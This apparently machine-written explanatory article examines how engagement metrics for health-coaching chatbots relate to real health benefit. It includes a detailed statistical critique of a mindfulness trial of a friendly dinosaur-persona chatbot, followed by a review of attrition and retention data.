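# When a friendly health-coaching chatbot raises engagement: how to tell benefit from harm to users

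## Health-coaching chatbots and what is measured about them

A health-coaching chatbot is a program that talks with people, usually by text on a phone, to help them take up and keep a healthy habit such as walking, eating better, giving up cigarettes or meditating. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) defines health coaching as a patient-centred way of supporting behaviour change that emphasises intrinsic motivation, goal setting and skills. The main reason for automating it is that human coaches are expensive and there are too few of them.

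Fu, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, found 43 studies of text-based AI health-coaching chatbots published before March 2024. The most common target was physical activity (18 studies), followed by stress (16) and diet (11), and some chatbots covered several. In 27 studies the chatbot was a "routine coach" that followed a fixed schedule. In 12 it was an assistant that people consulted when they wanted, and four combined the two. Large companies now sell such coaches to the public. Google (2026) reports feedback from more than 500,000 users during its Health Coach's trial period, and since May 2026 it has offered the finished version worldwide for $9.99 a month.

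### A week with a coach

Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe a week of chatbot coaching in unusual detail in *Bloom*. Bloom is a Stanford University phone app for physical activity, with a chatbot called Beebo. In the first conversation, Beebo asks about the user's reasons for wanting to be more active, past attempts, obstacles and resources. It then proposes a plan for the coming week that specifies the type, length, intensity and timing of each activity, such as a moderate 20-minute walk at 8 a.m. on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The user can accept or change the plan. Beebo and the user also discuss what might get in the way and set a time for the next check-in.

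Each morning the user gets a message about the day's activities, and each evening one that celebrates or invites reflection. Another arrives 15 minutes after each planned activity. If the user's watch has recorded the activity, the message congratulates the user; if not, it offers a chance to mark the activity as done or reschedule it. A flower on the phone's lock screen grows as the user completes the plan. At the weekly check-in, Beebo reviews the records alongside the user's own account. If the user completed the plan, Beebo praises them and may suggest a slightly harder one. If not, it returns to the user's motives and obstacles and proposes a simpler plan. The user can also open the chat at any hour, which few human coaches could offer.

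Google's product has much the same structure, with an introductory conversation, weekly targets, daily suggestions that account for progress and even the weather, and an "Ask Coach" button. Other programmes offer much less, and some are little more than an email with links to an exercise and a chatbot.

### Scripted coaches and language-model coaches

In a scripted chatbot, developers write every reply in advance, and fixed rules pick one. This gives developers close control over what users read but makes the chatbot rigid. *A Beginner’s Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm exhausted, so I didn't go for a walk today." A rule-based system might match the words "didn't go" and record a failure to follow the plan, but miss the exhaustion, which a coach would want to ask about.

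A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, composes a new reply each time, using patterns learned from large amounts of text. It can respond to the exhaustion, but it can also stray from the programme or give bad advice, so developers add controls. In Bloom, one set of instructions determines the topic and moves on only when a separate check finds the current topic finished. Another chooses a technique from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of telling them what to do. Summaries of earlier conversations act as a memory, and a filter screens each reply for five kinds of harm, including unsafe exercise advice and encouragement of disordered eating.

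Many systems fall between the two designs. MIBot, a chatbot for smokers described in *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions*, asks scripted questions and uses a language model only to reflect the answers back. The label "AI chatbot" also covers older technology. More than half of the chatbots that Fu and colleagues reviewed ran on no-code platforms such as Google Dialogflow, and *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes earlier exercise coaches as programs that recognised what a user wanted and followed a template. Results from these older systems may not hold for a coach that can talk about anything.

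Language models have also made it easy to give a chatbot a persona, meaning a character with a name, a tone, a backstory and a social manner. A paragraph of written instructions is enough. Three of the 12 studies that Incze and colleagues reviewed varied the role assigned to the model, and the role affected the content of the advice as well as its tone. In one of the three, extreme roles sometimes led to unsafe recommendations.

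### The chain from reminder to wellbeing

A programme might ask people to do ten minutes of mindfulness a day, which means sitting quietly and paying attention to the breath or the body without judging what comes up. This example is a daily version of the three-week programme in *Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions* (Kumar, Yoo and colleagues, 2024), which emailed people a link to a ten-minute video every other day. Several things have to happen for such a programme to do anybody lasting good, and researchers can measure each of them.

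| Link | What happens in the example | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The person opens the email | Share of emails opened |
| Chatbot use | The person chats with the coach | Messages sent, or minutes of chat, per week |
| Programme use | The person starts the video and finishes it | Share of reminders that lead to a started exercise, and to a finished one |
| Intention | The person plans to carry on | Stated likelihood of practising, from 1 (not likely at all) to 7 (extremely likely) |
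| Sustained practice | The person still practises after the emails and the chatbot have stopped | Days of practice in one week, three months after the programme |
| Outcome | The person is less stressed in ordinary life | Change in the score on the Perceived Stress Scale, a standard questionnaire |

The steps don't always happen in the order a table suggests. Some people will skip the chatbot and go straight to the video, and an intention can form before or after the first exercise. Programme use and the habit itself also overlap until the reminders stop, because anyone who finishes the video has practised mindfulness for ten minutes.

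As an outcome, "stress" can refer to two quite different measurements. Kumar and colleagues asked people to rate their stress from 0 to 10 on a slider just before and just after each session. A drop in these ratings may mean only that ten quiet minutes are calming. The Perceived Stress Scale asks about the past month, which is closer to what people hope to change when they take up meditation.

"Engagement" can mean chatbot use, programme use or the feeling of being involved, so a report of higher engagement could refer to any of them. "Adherence" also has several meanings. Broadly, it is how far people do what a programme prescribes. Fu and colleagues define it as behaviour that matches agreed advice, but some writers on digital health use it for logins and completed modules, so a person can score well on one measure of adherence and badly on the other.

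Most people stop using health apps, so designers have good reason to work on the early links. These are also easier to measure, because a server logs every click, while measuring sustained practice requires people to answer questions months later, when many have lost interest in the study. Of the 43 studies in Fu and colleagues' review, 37 measured engagement and 33 measured some health behaviour or related result, but ten tested a chatbot that people used only once, which can show an intention but not a habit. Of the 12 studies reviewed by Incze and colleagues, many were simulations without real users, and one evaluated clinical outcomes.

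An early link can therefore become a proxy, a measure that stands in for what matters because it is easier to observe. Kumar and colleagues give the usual defence, that engagement may not change behaviour by itself but is a precondition for changing it. This is reasonable, since people who never open the video will not benefit from it. But suppose a chatbot doubles the number of people who start the exercises, and all the extra starters give up when the emails end. The figures for programme use will look excellent, but three months later no more people will be meditating than before.

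### Trials, control groups and effect sizes

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so that the groups are alike on average at the start and a later difference can reasonably be attributed to the treatment. The control group does not get the treatment being tested, and what it gets instead affects what the trial can show. Jörke and colleagues gave their control group the Bloom app without the language model, so their comparison can show the effect of the language model but not the value of the app as a whole.

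Improvement is hard to interpret without a control group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026) discusses a month-long study of mental health chatbots in which roughly half of the participants who began with clinical symptoms no longer had them at a level of clinical concern by the end. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and some recover anyway, so we can't tell from the study how many of these participants would have improved without a chatbot.

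An effect size expresses a difference in a common unit, so that results from different scales can be compared. The best-known version, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals vary:

*d* = (average in the coached group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

If stress scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the coached group ends 3 points lower than the control group, the effect is half a standard deviation. By convention this is a medium effect, about the size that a careful observer would notice unaided. Statistical significance, by contrast, means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference so large. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that the coaching had no effect.

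Fu and colleagues collected 120 comparisons from 33 studies and found that 98 of them (82%) showed a change in the beneficial direction. That count includes results that were not significant, and some of the comparisons were only between the same people's scores before and after. Only 43 of the 120 exceeded 0.5. Even that number is generous if the review applied its cut-off as printed, because the cut-off also covers odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference. Fourteen of the 43 studies were randomised trials. That is a modest improvement on *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* (Aggarwal, Tam and colleagues, 2023), which found four randomised trials among 15 studies and nine that measured people before and after with no control group.

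### Why designers add a persona

The case for a friendly persona draws on research on human helpers. People stay with online health programmes longer when a coach phones or writes to them, and Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011), in *Supportive Accountability*, attribute this to accountability, the expectation that they may have to explain their actions or inaction to somebody. On their model, accountability works best when people see the coach as trustworthy, kind and expert, have had a say in the goals, and answer for steps they control (doing the exercise) rather than for results (feeling less stressed). An emotional bond probably strengthens the effect. The model is about programme use, and Mohr and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether people follow the behavioural advice. They also warn that a target such as three logins a week can lead people to log in perfunctorily.

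Whether a chatbot can supply any of this is an open question, since Mohr and colleagues define the necessary "social presence" as the presence of another human being. They also described their model as untested in clinical programmes. Kwok, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions*, reviewed 36 later studies of human support and found that few looked explicitly at the bond with the coach or the coach's legitimacy, the parts of the model that a friendly persona relies on. *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* reports a randomised trial in which phone coaching did not significantly increase people's sense of accountability. One explanation the paper gives is that the website's "human tone" had already created some, which hints that a friendly persona might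 do the same. Another is that too many participants had dropped out for the trial to detect a difference.

Self-determination theory, a broader account of motivation, holds that people need autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). When a programme meets these needs, people come to pursue its goal for their own reasons, and this motivation lasts. Mohr and colleagues point out that change based on outside pressure or reward tends to fade once these are removed.

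A coach that asks what the user wants can support autonomy, and well-judged praise can support competence. Friendliness appeals mainly to relatedness, which may be the weakest of the three levers. *Vincular Project* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis) of 74 intervention studies that found a large effect on autonomy, a moderate one on competence, and only small ones on relatedness and motivation. Those studies were not about chatbots with personas, so they support only modest expectations.

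### When only the early links improve

Mindy, the friendly dinosaur chatbot in Kumar and colleagues' programme, prompted the question of how to interpret a health coach that raises engagement but doesn't improve the later outcomes it is meant to lead to. The lack of later improvement could be harmless, the result of a weak test, or a warning sign of harm.

When a trial finds that engagement rose but detects no change in practice or stress, there are three possible explanations, all of which would produce the same rise in the engagement figures. Users may have had some pleasant conversations, done a few more exercises than they otherwise would have, and been no worse off. The trial may have been too small or too short to detect a change, or lost too many people before the final questionnaire. More worryingly, users may have been coming back for the chatbot, and the time they gave it, or their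 growing reliance on it, may have harmed them in ways that nobody measured.

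## The mindfulness trial in which a friendly chatbot raised engagement

Kumar and colleagues tested Mindy in the second of two experiments, which they reported in a preprint in July 2024. They published the paper in 2025 in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* with an almost identical abstract; the statistics below come from the preprint. According to the abstract, two chatbots raised people's intention to practise mindfulness, but only one of them, "featuring a friendly persona", significantly improved engagement with the exercises. These two findings come from separate experiments, run eleven months apart with different people and different chatbots, although the abstract can be read as describing a single experiment in which the persona made the difference.

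### One session with 502 crowdworkers

In January 2023 the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Of the 866 who responded, 502 passed the attention checks. Everyone read a short text about mindfulness and its benefits. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to receive or skip each of three extras, in this order: a conversation with an information chatbot, a video teaching mindful breathing, and a conversation with a reflection chatbot. They made each assignment separately, so this 2×2×2 design produces eight groups, from the text alone to the text with all three extras. Its advantage is that every comparison uses all 502 people, because about half of them got each extra.

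Both chatbots ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The information chatbot explained mindfulness activities and answered questions. The reflection chatbot asked open questions and helped people plan when to practise. Neither had a name or a backstory, but their written instructions called for humour and empathy.

At the end, people rated how likely they were to practise mindfulness, from 1 to 7. The researchers analysed the ratings with *F* statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation inside them. A value near 1 is what chance alone would typically produce. Both chatbots raised stated intention, and so did the video:

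- information chatbot: *F*(1, 494) = 5.49, *p* < .05
- video: *F*(1, 494) = 5.51, *p* < .05
- reflection chatbot: *F*(1, 494) = 7.60, *p* < .01

None of the combinations did significantly more or less than the sum of their parts.

With this many people, those values correspond to about a fifth of a standard deviation for the information chatbot and for the video, and a quarter for the reflection chatbot. These effects are small by convention. People gave the ratings minutes after the activity, as part of a paid task, and 93% of them already had some experience with mindfulness. Those who got no chatbot spent less time on the subject, so a few extra minutes with a good web page might have had as large an effect.

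Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the accuracy of the chatbots' replies. In one conversation they reproduce, a participant asks whether mindfulness can remove toxins from the body. The information chatbot replies that there is some evidence for this and cites a study of cortisol, a stress hormone and not a toxin. A rise in intention is less welcome if claims like this one caused part of it.

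People liked the information chatbot's clear, non-judgmental answers but found it repetitive and a little mechanical. Some wanted small talk, and one wanted to discuss thoughts and feelings with it as they would with "a friend or counselor". The researchers built Mindy in response.

### Three weeks with a friendly dinosaur

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 54 people by word of mouth, including through other participants. Most were students, and about a third described themselves as beginners. Each person got ten emails, starting in the third week of December 2023. Each email linked to a few questions about stress and awareness, then a mindfulness video chosen at random from six, then more questions.

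The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to have access to a reflection chatbot after each video. Independently, they randomly assigned half of all participants to receive a second link in their emails, which opened Mindy at any time of day. Both chatbots now ran on GPT-4, a more capable model.

Mindy is a Microceratus, a small horned dinosaur. The researchers avoided a human character because earlier research suggested that overly human-like agents make people uncomfortable. Mindy is instructed to be warm and empathetic, make dinosaur jokes, and lead short exercises in the chat. It is also supposed to ask whether the user has done the day's exercise, with "playful nudges if not". If the user goes off topic, Mindy is supposed to return to mindfulness and suggest talking to friends about other things.

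The group with access to Mindy started exercises at an 18% higher rate than the group without, and finished them at a 12% higher rate. The reflection chatbot did not significantly change either rate.

| Measure | People in the analysis | Access to Mindy | Reflection chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting exercises | 54 | 18% higher, *p* < .01 | No significant difference |
| Finishing exercises | 54 | 12% higher, *p* < .001 | No significant difference |
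| Perceived stress over the past month | 20 | No significant effect, *p* = .96 | Lower, but not significantly, *p* = .07 |
| Positive mood | 20 | No significant effect, *p* = .53 | No significant effect, *p* = .16 |
| Negative mood | 20 | No significant effect, *p* = .85 | Lower, but not significantly, *p* = .10 |
| Mindfulness: observing | 20 | Higher, *p* < .05 | No significant effect, *p* = .73 |
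| Mindfulness: describing | 20 | Higher, *p* < .05 | No significant effect, *p* = .16 |
| Mindfulness: three other subscales | 20 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The researchers assigned people at random, recorded what they did over three weeks instead of asking them to predict it, and registered their analysis plan publicly. Few of the studies in the reviews by Fu and colleagues and by Incze and colleagues did as much. But the main result is weaker than it looks in the table.

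### Nobody asked Mindy's users about their intentions

The researchers measured intention only in the first experiment, before they had created Mindy. They did not measure it in the three-week trial, so it would be wrong to cite this paper as showing either that the friendly chatbot raised programme use without raising intention or that it raised both.

The reflection chatbot comes closer to showing a gap between intention and behaviour. In the single session, it had the largest effect of the three extras on what people said they would do. When a revised version ran for three weeks, people with access to it did no more exercises than people without. Kumar and colleagues conclude that first impressions of a chatbot can mislead, and participants' comments support this. Many liked the reflection chatbot in January, but most of those who used it in December found it repetitive. However, the researchers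 point out that the experiments differed in the people, the model and the amount of contact. No experiment tracked whether the same people did what they had said they would do.

The trial also did not measure whether participants kept practicing mindfulness after it ended, because the last questionnaire came at the end of the three weeks.

### Ten averages or 54 people

The *p* values for starting and finishing exercises come from a Mann–Whitney *U* test. This test pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts the pairs in which the first group's member has the higher score. If the groups don't differ, that happens in about half of the pairs. For groups of size *m* and *n*:

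expected *U* = *mn* ÷ 2

standard deviation of *U* = √(*mn*(*m* + *n* + 1) ÷ 12)

Kumar and colleagues report *U* = 90 with *p* < .01 for starting exercises, and *U* = 96 with *p* < .001 for finishing them. If the 54 people were split into two groups of 27, the expected *U* would be 364.5, with a standard deviation of 57.8. Both reported values would then be more than 4.6 standard deviations from the expected value, and both *p* values would be a few in a million. The result for starting exercises would also be the stronger of the two, because 90 is further from 364.5, but the paper reports it as the weaker.

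Two groups of ten fit the reported results much better. They make 100 pairs, with an expected *U* of 50, so 96 is more extreme than 90. The exact two-sided *p* values are about .0015 for 90 and .00013 for 96, and each matches its printed threshold.

The two groups of ten most likely come from the ten reminders. For each reminder, the researchers probably calculated the share of each group that did the exercise, then compared the Mindy group's ten shares with the other group's ten. The groups could instead be the 20 people who filled in the final questionnaire, if they split evenly, but the paper states that this analysis used data from all 54 participants. This is an inference from the printed numbers. The analysis code and anonymised data that accompany the paper would confirm or refute it.

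The distinction matters because the ten averages in each group come from the same people. Suppose that Mindy has no effect on anybody, and that 15 of the 54 participants are enthusiasts who do every exercise while the other 39 do none. If ten of the enthusiasts land in the Mindy group and five in the other, the Mindy group's rate will be 37% at every reminder and the other group's 19%. In a test on the reminder averages, the Mindy group will be ahead in all 100 pairs, and the *p* value will be about .00001. But random assignment produces a split of enthusiasts at least this uneven more than one time in five.

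Comparing averages shows that these 54 people behaved consistently from one reminder to the next, but it provides very little evidence about whether another 54 would show the same gap. A test that counts each person once could still find a real effect, and would be quick to run with the data available. If the inference is right, though, the published *p* values greatly overstate the evidence that Mindy raised programme use.

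### What else came with the persona

Even if the difference is real, the persona may not have caused it. The group without Mindy had no such chatbot, not even a plainer version, so access to Mindy combined a friendly character with information, coaching questions about the day's exercise, and an email that looked different. A plain chatbot that asked "Have you done today's exercise?" might have worked just as well.

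The email alone could have raised engagement, since even people who never spoke to Mindy may have found an email with a dinosaur in it more inviting. Chatbot use is supposed to explain the result, but the paper contains no count of how many people opened the link to Mindy, how many messages they sent or how long they stayed. Several participants also said that reminders had gone to their junk folders, and spam filters may have treated the two versions of the email differently.

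The reflection chatbot gives another reason to doubt that friendliness explains the result. Its instructions also ask for a tone that is "friendly, humorous, and empathetic", although the abstract's contrast makes it sound unfriendly. In the sample conversations it jokes about cats and Netflix and calls one user a "Mindful Marvel". One participant liked its questions because they prompted reflection that would not otherwise have happened, but others complained of a patronising self-help tone. Both chatbots were therefore designed to be friendly, but only Mindy was associated with more exercise. Mindy also had a name, a character, a place in the email before the exercise and an instruction to nudge. People met the reflection chatbot only after watching the video, too late for it to influence whether they started that day.

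### Stress, mood and mindfulness after three weeks

Only 20 of the 54 participants answered the questionnaires at both the start and the end. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these were mainly the actively engaged participants. Such people can differ from those who left in ways that distort a comparison.

After adjusting for each person's starting score, the analysis found no effect of Mindy on perceived stress (*F*(1, 16) = 0.002, *p* = .96). A trial of 20 people is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that Mindy "could not effectively influence perceived stress levels". If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation in either direction. Mindy could have reduced or increased stress by more than half a standard deviation, a "medium" effect, and this trial might well have missed it. The same limitation applies to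 the results on the two mood scales.

The evidence for gains in mindfulness is also weak. On a questionnaire with five subscales, people with access to Mindy scored higher on "observing" (*F*(1, 16) = 4.55) and "describing" (*F*(1, 16) = 6.6), which concern noticing one's experiences and putting them into words. The researchers suggest that talking to Mindy gave people practice at this, and it might have. But the *p* values are about .049 and .02, and the trial had eight outcome scales. If the scales were independent, a chatbot with no effect would still produce at least one "significant" result in about a third of such trials. Neither gain would be significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

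The reflection chatbot did not raise programme use, but it came closer than Mindy to a statistically significant reduction in perceived stress (*p* = .07). With so few participants, this is only weak evidence. Still, anyone choosing between the two chatbots on engagement alone would pick Mindy, even though the stress scores slightly favour the reflection chatbot.

### Ratings before and after each session

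People rated their stress just before and after each session. Their ratings fell significantly among those with Mindy (*p* < .05) but not among those without (*p* = .12). This does not show that Mindy made the sessions more calming, because the change could be the same size in both groups but significant in only one because that group supplied more data.

That seems to have happened here. The reported *U* and *p* values are consistent with about 57 rated sessions in the Mindy group and about 21 in the other. If those counts are right, a rating from before a session was higher than one from after a session in roughly 60 to 65% of the possible pairs in both groups. The sessions appear to have been about equally calming with and without Mindy, but the Mindy group had more of them.

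These inferred counts also help explain what "12% higher" means. Each group of 27 received 270 reminders. If every finished session produced a set of ratings, people without Mindy finished an exercise after about 8% of reminders and people with Mindy after about 21%. The gap of 13 percentage points is close to the reported 12, so the published figures are probably percentage points too. Over three weeks, the average person without Mindy would have finished fewer than one of the ten exercises, and the average person with Mindy about two. That is a large relative improvement, but two ten-minute videos in three weeks would probably do little to reduce stress.

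*Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* describes a randomised trial that directly compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list. It tested whether the change over time differed between the two groups, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Overall wellbeing generally improved among chatbot users, but not by enough to distinguish them from the waiting-list group. If the researchers had looked only at the chatbot group, they could have reported a success. The interaction was significant for mindfulness, which after ten days had risen in the chatbot group but not in the waiting-list group. By one month it had risen in both groups, though by less in the waiting-list group.

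Kumar and colleagues report no significant differences in wellbeing apart from the two mindfulness subscales. In the discussion, however, they write that the sociable chatbot was "effective in improving engagement and well-being". Their data don't support the claim about wellbeing.

### How Kumar and colleagues explain the result

The researchers offer two explanations for Mindy's apparent success. One, from self-determination theory, is that chatting with Mindy was fun and people are more motivated to do things they enjoy. The other is a habit loop, in which the invitation to talk to Mindy leads to the exercise and the pleasant conversation is an immediate reward. But people could talk to Mindy whether or not they had done the exercise, so the reward gave them little reason to do it, a problem the researchers touch on in the trial's limitations. The nudges are a simpler explanation, and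 the paper's discussion doesn't separate their effect from that of Mindy's friendliness.

To explain the lack of a clear effect on wellbeing, the researchers point out that stress fell in every group, so the videos and reminders may already have produced most of the possible benefit. That could be true, but every participant got the videos and reminders, so the trial can't show that these caused the improvement. The study also ran across the winter holidays, when many students would have been less stressed anyway. The researchers also suggest that the reflection chatbot made people judge their own stress more accurately, which could hide a real benefit. This is hard to test without an independent measure of stress, and it could excuse almost any disappointing result.

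They also suggest that AI coaches in mental health, education and financial management could benefit from more human-like behaviour. They call engagement with ChatGPT "lackluster" because only about 14% of its monthly users were active on a given day, against 60–65% for social media. Character.ai, where people talk to historical or fictional characters, had a "stickiness" score of 41%, which they take as a sign of how appealing human traits can be. The reference they give for these figures is a 2018 paper on a weight-control chatbot, which is older than either service.

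This is an odd standard for a health coach. Stickiness measures how often people come back to a service, and a person who has learned to meditate may no longer need Mindy. The researchers warn that human-like chatbots can lead to inappropriate reliance, emotional dependence and damage to real-life relationships, and they gave Mindy no memory of earlier conversations to reduce the risk. If a user mentioned one, Mindy was to joke about its "dinosaur memory". Some participants saw the missing memory as a drawback and asked for it. The trial didn't measure dependence, so it can't show whether users were at risk of it or whether leaving memory out protected them.

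## Working out what an engagement figure counts

Engagement figures are often ambiguous, like the "12% higher" rate of finished exercises for Mindy, which probably means percentage points. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs the answers to four questions:

1. What did the researchers count: chatbot use, programme use or a feeling of involvement?
2. Whom did they count: everyone who signed up, everyone who started, or only those still there at the end?
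3. What period does the figure cover, and when did the researchers decide that somebody had stopped?
4. How much use did the programme's designers intend?

### Counts and denominators

The studies that Fu and colleagues reviewed report average sessions of 5 to 21 minutes, totals of 245 to 547 messages per user, and weekly check-in rates of a little over 60%. Others report satisfaction or perceived usefulness. Perski, Blandford and colleagues (2016), in *Conceptualising engagement with digital behaviour change interventions*, count attention, interest and affect as part of engagement, as well as the extent of use. These measures can give different results even within one study. In one diet and exercise programme, 90% of participants stayed to the end of the study, but the average participant completed only 63% of the weekly check-ins. Loughnane, Laiti and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic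 review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching*, found that engagement measures varied so much across 35 studies that comparison was limited.

Averages can also hide how few people finish. *Adherence, Acceptability, and Sexual Health Outcomes of the Odeya App–Based Intervention* describes a trial in which 29 women with endometriosis got an app with eight modules. On average they completed 61% of the content, but only ten (34%) finished all eight modules. A summary could give either percentage as the completion rate.

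None of this is engagement with the health behaviour itself, which *Understanding Health Behavior Technology Engagement* (Cole-Lewis, Ezeanochie and Turgiss, 2019) calls "Big E".

The choice of denominator matters just as much for an engagement figure. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study of daily messages about exercise. Ninety-three people enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment, and 28 filled in the final questionnaire. So 30% of those who enrolled reached the end, or 52% of those who started. Participants also had a financial reason to continue, since the study paid nothing for less than 14 days of participation and up to 90 Canadian dollars for completing everything.

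Figures "per active user" leave out people who have an app but don't open it. Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019), in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, analysed independently collected data on 93 popular Android apps. Active users of the typical mindfulness app spent 21 minutes a day on it, but an active user was somebody who opened the app that day, and only about 4% of the people who had such an app installed did so. Averaged over everyone with the app installed, the time was less than one minute a day, though this is a rough calculation because both numbers are medians across apps. A chatbot that drove away its casual users would raise its minutes per active user even if nobody used it for longer.

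### How people leave

In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) observed that a substantial proportion of people stop using the programme or drop out of the trial in any trial of an online health programme. Only 12 of the 1,161 users of an online programme for panic disorder completed all 12 weeks. Eysenbach argued that researchers should study these losses instead of playing them down.

"Attrition" can mean that people stop using the programme (*nonusage attrition*) or that they stop answering the researchers' questionnaires (*dropout attrition*). People who lose interest often do both, but someone can abandon an app and still fill in every form. *Attrition Revisited* explains that nonusage makes a trial underestimate what the programme could do for people who used it properly, while heavy dropout leaves researchers unable to tell what happened to the missing people. Both problems occurred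 in Kumar and colleagues' mindfulness trial, where most people did few of the exercises and only 20 of the 54 completed the follow-up.

The timing of the losses can help to explain them. If a constant proportion of the remaining users leaves in each period, then after time *t*:

share still using the programme = (1/2)^(*t* ÷ *h*)

Here *h* is the "usage half-life", the time it takes for half of the users to stop. This curve is usually called exponential decay, but Eysenbach calls it logarithmic because it becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In one of Eysenbach's examples, a study offered 58 people an online system for managing heart failure. Sixteen still used it after one year, eight after two years and four after three. From the first year to the third, these numbers fit the curve with a half-life of one year.

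Other programmes may have an S-shaped curve. People stay at first out of curiosity, then many leave disappointed, until only a stable group of committed users remains. In an L-shaped curve, most people leave almost at once, without this curious phase. The S-shaped curve is a particular concern with a chatbot persona, because a joking dinosaur might hold people's curiosity for a few extra weeks without increasing the number who stay long term. A short trial would record this as better engagement.

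The setting also affects how quickly people drop out. In a trial of MoodGYM, an online depression programme, 41 of 182 participants (22.5%) completed all five modules, but on the open website only 97 of 19,607 users (0.5%) did. Eysenbach attributes the slower dropout in the trial to "push" factors, such as research assistants contacting participants. People who volunteer for a trial may also be keener than casual visitors. Either way, a coach's completion rate in a trial is a poor predictor of its completion rate after public release.

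Attrition is most misleading when it differs between groups. Six weeks into the MoodGYM trial, the researchers could still follow up 89% of the control group but only 75% of the MoodGYM group. If the less motivated people dropped out, the remaining MoodGYM users would be more motivated than the controls and might do better for that reason alone.

### Retention in everyday use

Baumel and colleagues had retention data, collected between August 2017 and July 2018, for 59 of the apps they studied. Of the people who opened an app on the day they installed it, a median of 69% opened it the next day, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. Mindfulness apps had slightly higher retention, at 4.7% on day 30. Studies usually report far higher retention. *We Have Spent Time, Money, and Effort* cites a review in which retention in self-help mental health programmes ranged from 40% to 100%.

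These app data predate today's language-model coaches. A later review, *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps* (Kidman, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to show much better retention. It covered 18 studies of publicly available apps, with more than 525,000 participants in total, and found that a median of about 70% of users had stopped by day 100. That leaves about 30% still using the apps, nine times the share that Baumel and colleagues found on day 30.

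Much of this gap probably comes from definitions. Baumel and colleagues counted only people who opened the app on that particular day. The studies in the later review defined abandonment in various ways, such as seven days, 14 days or four weeks without use. Someone who meditates every Sunday has not abandoned the app by any of these definitions, but has only about a one-in-seven chance of being counted on day 30. The apps and their users also differed. In two of the studies, half of the users left within days, while in another, half had left after about 240 days.

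The newest figures are from Germany, where doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe certified health apps and public health insurance pays for them. For *Digital Health Applications for Mental Disorders in Germany Among Users and Nonusers*, Höfer, Wasem and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had received an activation code for a mental health app in the first half of 2023. Of the 700 who answered the question about completing the programme, 58% said they had. The figure was 76% among people over 60 and 44% among those aged 18 to 40.

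A prescription may well make people take an app more seriously. But only 769 of the 2,000 users the researchers invited took part, and people who gave up in the first week had less reason to return a questionnaire. If nobody outside the 700 finished, the completion rate would be about 20%.

The survey also shows why intended use matters. The standard prescription lasts 90 days, but only 28% of the people who reported completing their programme also reported actively using it for more than 12 weeks. Some of the programmes are designed to take less time, so many of the rest may have done everything the designers asked of them. An analysis that required 90 days of use would count them as dropouts.

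### Enough use to get the result

People sometimes stop using a chatbot because they have got what they wanted from it. In *Understanding and Promoting Effective Engagement With Digital Behavior Change Interventions*, Yardley, Spring and colleagues use the term "effective engagement" for enough engagement to achieve the intended result. How much is enough depends on the person and the habit. According to *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change in Health*, a set of recommendations from an international workshop, some people may learn a skill or start a habit after one period of thorough use, while others may need brief reminders for a long time.

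Use may therefore decline over time when an app is working. *Digital Lifestyle Interventions to Support Healthy Gestational Weight Gain* describes a typical order in which people need the app until they have formed the habit, after which the habit is a better measure of success than app use. In the mindfulness example, a person might watch the videos for three weeks, learn the technique, and then meditate without the app, which would record them as a lost user.

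Engagement figures look the same whether someone stops using an app because they have learned what they needed or because they got bored. Baumel and colleagues found that the typical breathing-exercise app had a retention rate of 0.0% on day 30, and suggested that people may have stopped once they had learned the exercise. That is possible, but the researchers had no data on whether anyone had learned to breathe differently or felt better.

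In a survey by Höfer and colleagues, 18% of people who had not completed their programme, or were unsure whether they had, agreed that they stopped because the effect they wanted had already occurred. More said they lacked motivation (56%) or had noticed no benefit (39%). People could agree with several reasons, so these groups overlap. Still, it seems that some people leave health apps because they got the benefit they wanted, but most leave for other reasons.

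A company with poor retention can easily misuse the idea of effective engagement by claiming that its former users left because they had got what they needed. To use the idea honestly, researchers need to find out how much use of a programme produces the intended result, and then check that the people who left did get that result. Nobody has done this for Mindy, so we don't know whether two ten-minute videos are enough to help anybody.

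Chatbot use can rise without a rise in effective engagement. Suppose two versions of a coach lead to the same amount of exercise, but users of the friendlier version spend an extra hour a week chatting. The friendlier version takes more of their time for the same result. They may have enjoyed the extra hour, which is worth something, but the added use isn't evidence of better health.

### Does more use go with better results?

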